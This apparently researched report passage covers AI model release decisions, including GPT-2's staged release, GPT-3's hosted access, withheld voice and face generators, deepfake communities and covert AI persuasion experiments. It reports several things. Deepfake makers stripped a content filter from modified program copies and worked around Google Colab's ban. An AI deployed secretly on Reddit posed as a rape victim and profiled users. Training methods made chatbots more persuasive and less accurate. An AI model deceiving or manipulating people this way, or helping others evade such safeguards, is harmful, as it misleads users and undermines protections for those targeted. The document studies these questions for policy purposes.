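Staff at the Partnership on AI gave Salesforce's researchers a list of questions about releasing CTRL, such as why they might regret it a year later. Salesforce answered them in private and declined to show Shevlane the answers. The staff never recommended the release, and none of the Partnership's member organisations took part in the consultation, though Salesforce described it as a way to bring in values from across society.

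### Who waited for OpenAI

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2, and most of these groups had not released their largest models. Shevlane describes what the main groups did.

| Group | Model | What it released in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own version of GPT-2 | Nothing larger than OpenAI had released |
| AI21 Labs | HAIM | A 345-million version only |
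| NVIDIA | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | The training code, without the weights |
| Facebook and Harvard | A 1.4-billion model for research on detection | No weights |
| Washington and the Allen Institute | Grover | Code and smaller models in May, the largest in September |
| Brown University | OpenGPT-2 | The full weights in August |
| Salesforce | CTRL | The full weights in September |

The groups that waited didn't necessarily think GPT-2 was dangerous. AI21 Labs said that people overestimated the risk of fake news, but that it respected colleagues who had thought hard about the matter. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that releasing the model before OpenAI did would have been unfair after borrowing so much of its work, and that the company expected OpenAI to release it soon anyway. An OpenAI employee thought NVIDIA was avoiding bad publicity. Whatever their reasons, these groups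 kept several models offline, as OpenAI's schedule required.

Companies were better able to delay release than universities. Companies review papers before publication, employ lawyers and press officers, and can tell their researchers not to release something. A university department has little power to stop a release. Shevlane also counts nearly 500 organisations with papers at ICML in 2020, far too many for OpenAI to persuade one by one.

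Google worked against the staged release of GPT-2 even as its own researchers became more cautious. The company makes its own AI chips, and code for training a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip. If students rebuilt GPT-2 on Google's chips, people building on their work would probably rent the same ones. Google's free computing programme therefore helped Leahy and the Brown students, and its staff also assisted the Grover and CTRL teams. According to Gokaslan, the programme's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly to avoid headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

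In January 2020, Google researchers withheld the weights of a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, citing safety and bias. Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter model soon afterwards. Microsoft also released a smaller chatbot without the short piece of code that turns the model's calculations into text. This was a less convincing safeguard, because one of the researchers then linked to replacements that other people had written.

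### What the delay achieved

Shevlane calls staged release a "partial success" and estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2. This fits the timing of similar releases. Zellers was emailing out the largest Grover a little under four months after GPT-2 was announced, the Brown students published their replication of GPT-2 after six months, and CTRL was released in the seventh. Without these models, OpenAI's schedule would have made the wait almost nine months.

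This is good evidence that the norm changed what people released, but much weaker evidence that it reduced misuse, because nobody knows how much harm each month of delay prevented.

The rebuilds offer a rough test of whether the delay prevented misuse, because anybody could download an equivalent model for more than two months before OpenAI's final release. OpenAI kept monitoring and in November still reported no strong evidence of misuse. If GPT-2 had been as useful to propagandists as OpenAI feared in February, some sign might have appeared by then. So perhaps the delay prevented very little because few people wanted to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues note that producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision.

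But two months is a short time, and OpenAI couldn't see the people most likely to succeed at misusing the model. Misuse might also have begun only once there was a convenient app, as happened with deepfakes. Clark came to think the timing was the problem. In an essay that Willison quotes in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark compares forecasting AI risks to trading shares, where a trader can be right about what will happen and still lose money by being wrong about when.

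OpenAI had hoped that researchers and the public would use the time to prepare. It got four partner studies and a detector, but a colleague of the senior employee warned in April that they were far from having enough research to make good decisions. Solaiman observes that serious work on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so four months would have been little time even for a large group.

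The restrictions also helped cause the rebuilds. Zellers's group had asked for access, but OpenAI offered a limited demonstration of a smaller version, which didn't let them change how the model selected words, so they decided to build their own. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and couldn't get it. Shevlane concludes that a better way of giving researchers access would have made the delay last longer.

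However, more partners would have meant more chances of a leak, and somebody has to choose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes an independent "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would deny them access next time.

Leahy's change of mind is the clearest sign of the habit of caution that OpenAI also wanted. He accepted the norm while doubting that GPT-2 was dangerous, and several companies did much the same. It was still unclear whether the habit would hold for a model worth a lot of money, which OpenAI soon had.

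### GPT-3 and hosted access

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 that later won an award at NeurIPS. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and needed over 100 times as much computation to train. It could translate, answer questions and correct grammar when the user's request included a few examples. People generally couldn't tell its fake news articles from real ones.

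With GPT-3, OpenAI released no version for download. From June 2020 it let selected customers use GPT-3 through an API, which allowed it to scan the text going into and out of the model. OpenAI also checked developers before they built it into a product.

OpenAI could only decide whether to release the next version of GPT-2, but with GPT-3 it could refuse one application while allowing others, and change the rules as it learned more. It also no longer had to guess from forum posts how people were using the model. Outside researchers could test GPT-3 without holding a copy that might leak.

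The same controls let OpenAI charge for access. The API began as an internal tool that made it easier for staff to experiment, and they soon saw that it could be a product. A senior employee told Shevlane that OpenAI had some incentive to make money after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

Selling GPT-3 also undid some of OpenAI's precautions. The laboratory had delayed the paper by some months and made it dull on purpose because some staff worried about speeding up a race towards more powerful AI. Then early customers posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and worldwide searches for its name rose sharply in July. Leahy, who by then worked on such models full time, thought that showing how much could be gained simply by making models larger was potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done.

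Hosted access, though, kept models out of circulation far better than staged release did. Shevlane found no freely available equivalent of GPT-3 in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI had trained it. That May, Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size, but gave the full weights only to researchers who applied for them.

Shevlane attributes most of the difference to cost. Training GPT-3 took millions of dollars' worth of computing and a team of specialised engineers, so two students with free credits from Google could not repeat what happened in 2019. OpenAI did not need to persuade hundreds of research groups to wait, because nearly all of them were unable to build such a model. Hosted access also remained effective only because the few other organisations that could build one did not give it away.

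That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Willison reports in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) that by May 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in an hour and a half on a rented machine. The estimated cost for a small version of GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, was about $2,000. The full GPT-3 is 500 times larger, so that figure is a poor guide to the cost of rebuilding it.

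### Staging since GPT-3

OpenAI kept using staged release after GPT-3, including in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Its staff had worried about surveillance, but people outside the laboratory began using CLIP to steer image generators towards whatever a user described, which OpenAI had not expected. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this was informing the laboratory's thinking. CLIP is a stronger case for staged release than GPT-2, where the main finding from monitoring the smaller versions was an absence of misuse.

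Leading developers now mix these methods. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI relied on testing the model before releasing its weights, rather than on watching how smaller versions were used. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is closer to the partnerships around GPT-2, but its partners could fix what they found. Developers also keep some models entirely internal, at least for a time, such as those that found the weaknesses in cryptography.

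## Face, voice and video generators: what was withheld and where it reappeared

The cost of training kept GPT-3 out of general circulation for about two years. Face and voice generators are usually much smaller, so their developers can't count on the same protection. Microsoft's VASA-1, for example, turns one photograph and a sound recording into a video of the person speaking. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *VASA-1* that the model produced up to 40 frames a second on a desktop computer with a single gaming graphics card, so anyone who had the weights could have run it at home.

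### Public code, then closed models

The First Order Motion Model, a well-known early system that appeared at NeurIPS in 2019, makes the face in a photograph copy the movements of a person in a video. Wav2Lip, another well-known early system, appeared at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2020 and changes the lips in a video to match a new recording. Their developers put the code and trained models for both on GitHub, where people could download them to dub films or to make hoaxes.

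From 2023, large companies withheld several more capable models. In January 2023, Microsoft announced VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second clip, and published a paper and sample recordings but not the code or weights. Meta did the same in June with the speech generator it presented in *Voicebox* (2023), and Microsoft withheld VASA-1 in April 2024.

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) warns that people could use VALL-E to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate somebody, but it does not give this as the reason for withholding the model. Microsoft may also have had a commercial reason, since it sells speech software. VALL-E is therefore weaker evidence of a norm against misuse than the other two models.

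The VALL-E team's warnings soon became routine. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported the first system to match human recordings when imitating a voice it had not heard in training. Its passage on misuse is almost the same as the one in *VALL-E R* (2024), a paper from the same month about making such models faster and more reliable. In both, the researchers assume that the speaker has agreed to be imitated, and say that a version for real-world use should check for the speaker's approval and include a detector for synthetic speech.

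Meta and Microsoft did link the other two decisions to misuse. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Meta decided to withhold its speech model and code until synthetic speech became easier to detect, and was working on hidden fingerprints for the recordings. Microsoft's refusal was broader. Biometric Update, which covers identity technology, quotes the company as saying it had no plans to release a demo, an API, a product or further technical details of VASA-1, because people might use it to impersonate others. Microsoft said it would wait until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly.

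Researchers can test whether synthetic speech has become easier to detect, but nobody can be certain how other people will use a program. Microsoft's condition for releasing VASA-1 requires that certainty, so it could justify withholding the program forever.

### What the VASA-1 paper gave away

Microsoft withheld the VASA-1 program but published a good deal about how to build a similar one. Xu and colleagues describe the design and test which parts of it matter. They also compare VASA-1 with three earlier systems, MakeItTalk, Audio2Head and SadTalker, using a score that measures how far generated videos differ from real ones, so lower is better.

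| System | Distance from real video |
|---|---|
| MakeItTalk | 304.83 |
| SadTalker | 214.51 |
| Audio2Head | 209.77 |
| VASA-1 trained on a tenth of the data | 147.40 |
| VASA-1 | 105.88 |
| Real video | 29.25 |

Outsiders could already download code for the three earlier systems, so Microsoft was withholding an improvement on what the public had. The improvement was large by this measure, on which lower is better, because VASA-1 scored about half as much as the best earlier system. But the test used only 32 one-minute clips of 17 people, and a better score doesn't show how many more people a video would fool.

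The fourth row shows anyone planning a reimplementation that a group with about 50,000 video clips, a tenth of Microsoft's collection, could still expect to beat the earlier systems. Researchers include experiments like this because reviewers want to know why a method works, but a competitor can also use them to see where it can save money.

Xu and colleagues also trained a detector that distinguished VASA-1's videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. In their early experiments, adding VASA-1's videos to the training data helped detectors recognise other kinds of fake. Other people building detectors could not generate these videos for training without the model.

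### How long until an open equivalent appeared

One way to estimate what withholding achieved is to count the months until somebody released a similar model. The table below pairs each withheld system with a later, publicly downloadable one that does the same job in a similar way.

The counterpart to VALL-E is an independent developer's reimplementation of VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual version of the model. The counterpart to Voicebox is F5-TTS, a speech generator from a mainly academic group. The counterpart to VASA-1 is the system in *JoyVASA* (2024), which cites Microsoft's paper. VASA-1 and JoyVASA both use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it, to generate face and head movements from sound.

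| Withheld system | Where the paper appeared | What the company kept back | Similar open system | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E, January 2023 | Preprint | Code and weights | Reimplementation of VALL-E X, August 2023 | 7 |
| Voicebox, June 2023 | Preprint, then NeurIPS 2023 | Code and weights | F5-TTS, October 2024 | 16 |
| VASA-1, April 2024 | Preprint, then NeurIPS 2024 | Code, weights, hosted access and further technical details | JoyVASA, November 2024 | 7 |

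These models are matched by task and design. Outsiders can't compare their quality because they can't run the withheld ones. The seven-month gap between VASA-1 and JoyVASA is therefore an underestimate if JoyVASA's videos are less convincing, and an overestimate if an earlier open system was as good as VASA-1. If the standard is only making a photograph speak, there was no gap, because SadTalker could already do that when Microsoft announced VASA-1.

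Two of the gaps are as long as the upper end of Shevlane's four-to-seven-month estimate for GPT-2. Neither a short gap nor a long one proves whether withholding worked. Withholding may have had an effect even when the gap was short, because misusers had to do without the better model in the meantime, and a public release might have led to a convenient app within weeks. Open developers may have taken 16 months to match Voicebox because they lacked data and computing power, or because few of them tried.

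NeurIPS accepted the Voicebox and VASA-1 papers even though the researchers withheld the models and code. But these researchers worked for famous companies and could show impressive results. Reviewers might be less trusting of a doctoral student who withheld code.

### Volunteers who felt they had no control

Much of the software people use for deepfakes began outside companies and conferences. An anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available face-swapping program, and volunteers developed it into several open-source projects, whose code anyone may copy and change. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people who developed, moderated or used one of these projects. They chose the project because its leaders had publicly opposed unethical uses such as non-consensual pornography. Its support channels often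 had more than 500 users online at once.

The leaders had released their code under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, and they felt this left them very little control. They discussed adding a filter against pornographic images, or a watermark to show that a video was fake, but decided against restrictions because anybody could delete them from the code. They also feared that users would move to an unrestricted copy run by people who didn't enforce any rules.

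One participant disagreed. He thought a filter would stop many people, because most of those who want this kind of pornography just want the result and aren't interested in how the software works. He thought only very good programmers could remove the filter. Kamachee and colleagues make a similar argument for small obstacles when they discuss teenagers and image generators.

Many participants also thought deepfake software was inevitable. They said that if they stopped work, people would use a competing program. Others compared themselves to paint manufacturers, who aren't to blame for an offensive painting.

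The project's leaders refused to help people make pornography and banned those who asked. One leader said this was the best they could do. Another sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, but he still used the reports to improve it. The project's ethical policy affected what its members would discuss with strangers more than it affected the software.

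Widder and colleagues relied mainly on what eleven volunteers said about themselves. The volunteers' project was selected because its members were willing to discuss ethics, so other projects may well have been less scrupulous. The interviews also can't show whether people who were refused help gave up or went elsewhere.

### Where MrDeepFakes members got their tools

MrDeepFakes was the largest public site for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025. It grew after Reddit banned its original deepfakes forum in 2018. Timmerman and colleagues (2023) studied this migration and found that the bans had made members distrust mainstream platforms and had left MrDeepFakes as the only practical source of technical help, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024). Timmerman's group also found that the collections of face pictures members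 shared mostly showed female celebrities from English-speaking countries.

Han and colleagues collected data from the site in October and November 2023. It held about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, but 271 of the 1,942 people the researchers looked up fell far below its standard of fame, and 29 had no online presence they could find.

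Members gave friendly help in the site's technical forums, answering 80.6% of questions with a median wait of 3.4 hours. Han and colleagues conclude that refusing technical support does not prevent abuse. That may be slightly too strong, because their data exclude people who gave up before finding the site.

Filters didn't last long there either. One popular program, which needed very few pictures of the target, included a filter against sexual content, but seven of the nine modified copies that members linked to bypassed it. This supports the volunteers' belief that skilled users would remove a filter and share the result, but it doesn't show how many beginners the original filter deterred.

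Most of the videos came from two free community programs, DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap. Members preferred DeepFaceLab, partly because its developer did not object to sexual uses. To see what else they used, Han and colleagues extracted 936 GitHub links from the forum. The links led to 141 code repositories, 60 of which were directly connected to 43 academic papers. Thirteen of the papers came from the computer vision conference CVPR, and the other 30 came from 21 venues, including NeurIPS and ICML.

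The community followed research closely, and six of the papers had come out in 2023, the year of the study. However, a link on a forum doesn't show that anybody made a video with the code. The oldest of the 43 papers, from 2001, is about matching the colours of two images, which has many harmless uses in editing, so an ethics reviewer would have had no reason to stop it.

DeepFaceLab became popular without a conference publication. Its developers posted a preprint in 2020, and the journal *Pattern Recognition* published a version in 2023. Several of the preprint's authors appear to have been active members of MrDeepFakes. The two versions differ mainly in their discussion of abuse. In the journal version, the developers admit that people can use deepfakes for harassment and manipulation, but argue that suppressing their paper would not have stopped the technology. Neither version directly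 addresses sexual deepfakes, which were the program's main use on MrDeepFakes. The same program remained on GitHub after the developers added the discussion of abuse.

Even with free software, making a good deepfake video in 2023 took work. Experienced members recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face. Just 657 accounts had uploaded more than 95% of the videos. Custom videos were advertised at an average price of $87.50, and moderators warned buyers that any priced below about $50 would be of poor quality.

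### Adapted image models and paid services

Image generators removed much of this work, at least for still pictures. With a method called LoRA, a user can teach an existing model a new face by training a small add-on, leaving the original weights unchanged. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that people were making such add-ons from as few as 20 pictures, in about 15 minutes, on consumer hardware.

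A search of Civitai found 34,439 models that users had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80% used LoRA. Of the 100 most popular, 97 imitated women. Users applied the tag loosely, and at least one of the women had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

A small group shared many of the models here too. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model each, while one account had shared 975. Removing the most active accounts could therefore have considerably reduced the supply of new models.

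Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its image generator Flux with public weights. By December, 44.3% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai imitated real people. The timing suggests that the release made deepfakes easier or better, though Civitai was growing anyway. Black Forest Labs launched Flux as a company product, so no conference could have delayed it by rejecting a paper.

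LoRA came from academic research into adapting large language models to new tasks with less computation, and people now use it for many harmless purposes. Rules about models that can be used to manipulate people would probably not have covered it. To keep such methods away from people making deepfakes, a conference would have to restrict a large part of machine learning.

Hawkins and colleagues counted models and downloads, not images, and for ethical reasons did not run any of the models, so they could only infer sexual intent from labels. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. Some of the models may have been used for harmless fan art.

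People could also pay others to make the models or images they wanted, by offering rewards on Civitai. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 321 requests for deepfakes, 289 of which were of women. Only 24 were openly for adult content, which again may understate how many buyers wanted it. Across all requests, the share for adult content rose over time and was particularly high for video.

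Commercial "nudification" sites require the least skill. A customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person and receives a fake nude. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) studied twenty of these sites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. In an article for USENIX, the computing association that published their paper, they report that most sites paid people to bring in customers, with commissions of up to 50%. Some offered an API so that other people could build sites on the same service. Customers never see the code or weights, and probably don't know which model produced the picture.

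People making sexual deepfakes depended on conference papers mostly indirectly. The skilled makers on MrDeepFakes read research code but worked mainly with community programs. Civitai users downloaded other people's add-ons to models that companies had released. Customers of nudification sites bought a finished service. Withholding a paper's code would have slowed the skilled makers first. It would have slowed the others later, and only if their suppliers had needed that code.

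Much less is known about misuse of open voice models. MrDeepFakes had only 36 videos in its AI voice category, which suggests that voice cloning mattered little to that community in 2023. Fraudsters who clone voices have no reason to post their work publicly, so researchers can't count it in the same way.

### What code and model hosts did

Hosts and search engines can restrict access to a project after its release. Google removed the face-swapping project studied by Widder and colleagues from search results, and GitHub allowed only logged-in users to see it. One of the project's leaders said it wrote its public ethics statements in response. He also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift its restriction, and worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions.

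This pressure worked better than appeals to principle because the project's leaders wanted people to find their software. It changed the project's reputation and public behaviour but did not limit what the program could do. The leaders also thought GitHub was treating them unfairly, because a rival project linked directly to a pornographic site and apparently faced no such restrictions.

GitHub's enforcement was uneven in other cases too. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), GitHub quickly disabled another set of models after users complained, but left a face-swapping project online. It disabled the DeepFaceLab repository in August 2024, more than four years after the program's developers posted their preprint. By then people had downloaded the program and made modified copies, and MrDeepFakes members had linked to at least 13 of those copies.

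Computing services can also refuse to run deepfake software. Many MrDeepFakes members could not afford a powerful graphics card and used Google Colab, which lends computing power over the internet and has a free version. In May 2022 Google banned people from training deepfakes on it. Members complained that Colab kept disconnecting them, and soon shared workarounds. In July 2024 some still reported success, while others reported errors. Han and colleagues think such bans raise the cost of making deepfakes and may put off people with less skill or money, but their evidence is forum posts, not a count of videos.

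When Hawkins and colleagues compared the rules of Hugging Face and Civitai, Hugging Face banned content published without the explicit consent of the people in it. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive images of real people on its site but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so an uploader could comply with the wording by advertising such a model with a harmless picture.

| Models that imitate real people, December 2024 | Hugging Face | Civitai |
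|---|---|---|
| Among Stable Diffusion variants | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Among Flux variants | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Hugging Face had the stricter rule and far fewer of these models, but the rule may not be the reason. Civitai attracts people who make pictures as a hobby, while Hugging Face serves developers of all kinds. On Civitai, the researchers looked only at LoRA add-ons, the kind people mostly use for faces. Hugging Face still hosted almost 200 models that probably broke its rule, so it seems to have relied on complaints instead of looking for violations.

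Civitai was much stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making sexual images of them, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for realistic pictures of minors, which suggests Civitai could enforce a rule when it chose to. In May 2025, after the study period, it banned all models of real people.

### What happened when MrDeepFakes closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepFakes shut down, saying an essential service provider had permanently withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether the site's users stopped or moved elsewhere.

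They tracked posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other sites: the anonymous forum 4chan and two they don't name, to avoid advertising them. For each site, they looked for a combination of other kinds of pornography whose weekly activity had closely followed that of deepfakes before the closure, then used it to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the closure.

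Activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, and the increases lasted. On 4chan and one of the unnamed sites, they began only after the law passed and MrDeepFakes closed. On the other unnamed site, they began earlier, so the closure can't explain the whole rise there. The researchers found no sign that any of the sites was taking deepfakes down.

This looks like displacement, but the study doesn't show that total deepfake activity stayed the same. Nobody measured how many MrDeepFakes users stopped, and the increases elsewhere could be smaller than what the closure removed. AI images were also becoming more popular in general, which would raise deepfake activity without affecting other kinds of pornography. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the law and the closure as one event because they came too close together to separate their effects.

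The study also ended before much enforcement had begun. In June 2026 the US government used the Act to seize the domain names of two deepfake sites, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The Act requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a complaint and allows prison sentences of up to two years. People who ignored the law when it passed may react differently to prosecutions.

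### Datasets behind an application form

Some researchers who study deepfakes restrict access to their data instead of a model. Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *XPlainVerse*, built a collection of a million real and manipulated images, with written explanations of what gives the fakes away, to help people train detectors that can explain their answers. But examples of convincing fakes and of detectors' mistakes could also help somebody make fakes that are harder to detect.

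Anyone who wants the data must accept a licence that allows only non-commercial academic research and forbids sharing the images, hosting them publicly or using them for deception. The researchers did not release any generator's weights. They had made the fakes with image-editing models that were already available, some as hosted services and some with public weights, so the restriction doesn't stop anyone from making such images. It protects the examples and explanations, and complies with the terms of the older collections that supplied the real photographs.

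The results show why defenders need data like this. People shown fakes that had passed the researchers' quality checks judged them real 44.9% of the time and manipulated 46.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. Detectors trained on the collection did well on fakes from generators they had seen, with the best scoring 96.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms. On fakes from new generators, the same detector scored 25.1, and none of the five trained detectors scored above 42.3.

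Microsoft's 97.8% accuracy for VASA-1 came from videos made by the model the detector had trained on, so it may not hold for videos from other models. The XPlainVerse results also make Meta's condition for releasing its speech model look harder to meet. XPlainVerse covers only still images, but if speech detectors have the same weakness, a company could make its own recordings easy to detect and people would still struggle to recognise those made with other models.

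An approved user could still pass the images on, as with any gated download. People making sexual deepfakes may not need an academic dataset. Han and colleagues found 711 discussions on MrDeepFakes in which members shared collections of face pictures, and all but two of them were free.

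## Experiments on persuasive models

To find out how persuasive a chatbot is, researchers have to let it try to change real people's minds, which they don't have to do to build and test a face generator. This raises the question of whether they may influence people who don't know that anyone is trying to. A separate question is whether they should release the persuasive model, its prompts (the instructions they gave it) or the method they used to train it. A team that treats its participants well can still publish methods for producing propaganda. In 2025, a group at the University of Zurich deceived its participants but published nothing.

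### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. They can award a "delta" to anyone whose argument changes their mind, so researchers can use deltas to measure persuasion.

Over about four months, the Zurich researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder, a site that covers AI. To make the replies more effective, they also had a second AI system guess the recipients' age, race, gender, location and politics from their posting histories, the technology news site 404 Media reported.

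The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The forum's users did not know that they were in an experiment, that an AI was writing to them or that another AI had profiled them. On some of the accounts, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was harmless. According to the news site iAfrica, they had also misled the AI by telling it that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

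The forum banned AI-generated comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers, who apologised for breaking the rule but said that revealing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify it.

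The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. They asked for a public apology and wanted the university to block publication. They also objected that the researchers had started tailoring comments to individual users without a new ethics review, The Decoder reports.

A faculty ethics commission investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university said it had no power to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the study yielded important insights and the risks, including trauma, were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed and called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit also condemned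 the study. The company announced formal legal demands against the researchers, who scrapped the study after the backlash.

### What non-publication achieved

By then the researchers had already shared a draft. When the draft went offline on 30 April, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded. Journalists had also reported the main finding that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and had described the invented identities and the profiling. Abandoning the paper therefore kept very little from people planning covert campaigns, who could learn all this from the news.

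The finding spread without peer review, and reviewers would have had good reason to question it. A delta shows that someone publicly credited an argument, but not that their new opinion lasted. The AI also posed as a rape survivor, which gave it an authority that most commenters lack, so part of its advantage may have come from this deception.

The researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and suggested that networks of bots could blend into online communities. However, Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually hid 21 of their 34 accounts, according to Administrata, which reposted 404 Media's first report.

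Non-publication makes more sense as a penalty, because researchers need publications and losing one may discourage others from experimenting on people without their consent. The university's statement compared the value of the findings with the risks of the study and did not mention deterrence. Nobody has measured whether the case deterred anyone, and the penalty came too late to help the people the researchers had deceived.

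The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. This protects users from manipulation, but researchers cannot tell from an archive whether a new reply would have changed the original poster's mind.

### Covert persuasion with consent

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use without hiding that they were running an experiment. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they recruited 3,160 registered US voters to use a chatbot the researchers had built. The consent form warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Review boards at Yale and Columbia universities classed the study as exempt.

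In one experiment, some participants spent eight weeks using a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret instructions shifted support for basic income by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. One reason for the difference is that the secretly instructed chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of its users.

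Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew they were in a study, which might have made them wary. This is the usual scientific argument for deceiving participants. But the people who had the open conversation had received the same warning and still changed their minds, so the warning is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two results.

The researchers printed the secret instructions in full. These told the chatbot to explain basic income and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Publishing the instructions gives a misuser very little, because anyone who controls a chatbot could write similar ones and the experiment suggests that they hardly work. The wording may be more useful to defenders. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors check whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions have become more political,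 and the printed instructions show them what to look for.

### A training method and the conversations behind it

A method for training persuasive models is more useful than a prompt to someone who wants to misuse them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive.

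In one experiment, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated most persuasive. With this method, a small version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, shifted opinions by about 9 percentage points instead of 6. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

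Participants gave informed consent. The researchers published their analysis code and aggregated data but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. The paper explains the method well enough for a skilled group to attempt a reimplementation, but to train a reward model the group would need thousands of conversations with people's opinions measured before and after. These conversations are the most expensive part to reproduce, so withholding them for privacy also makes reimplementation harder.

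Many of the same researchers later withheld conversations from the study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, giving misuse as one reason. The study compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare, but AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

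The researchers released their code, the data needed to reproduce the results, the AI's prompts and 24 sample conversations. They withheld the remaining transcripts under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work. They did so because the transcripts often contained personal data and because people could use transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion to train persuasive models. The 2025 experiments had shown that such training works, so this concern was much more specific than most warnings about misuse. Other researchers still received measurements taken from the transcripts, so they could check the statistics without getting the training material.

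This mostly obstructs groups that can adapt a small model but can't afford to pay thousands of people to talk to it. A government or a large company could collect its own conversations.

Participants in the 2026 study gave informed consent too, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Consent didn't protect people from being misinformed. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 study, participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

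### Grading research on deceptive AI

Each of these teams decided for itself what to release, within its institution's rules. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes a common scale for research on AI that deceives people. It notes that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain harmful deceptive systems but exempts research, so researchers have no standard rules for building such systems.

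The framework is modeled on biosafety levels, which set a laboratory's precautions according to what a germ can do, regardless of what the scientists intend. Evaluators score a deceptive system from 1 to 4 on five questions about its possible misuse: how many ethical principles it could violate, how severe the harm could be, how hard it would be to reverse, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are. The highest score sets the level, so low scores on other questions can't offset one serious danger. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

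| Level | Example that Starace and colleagues classify | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|
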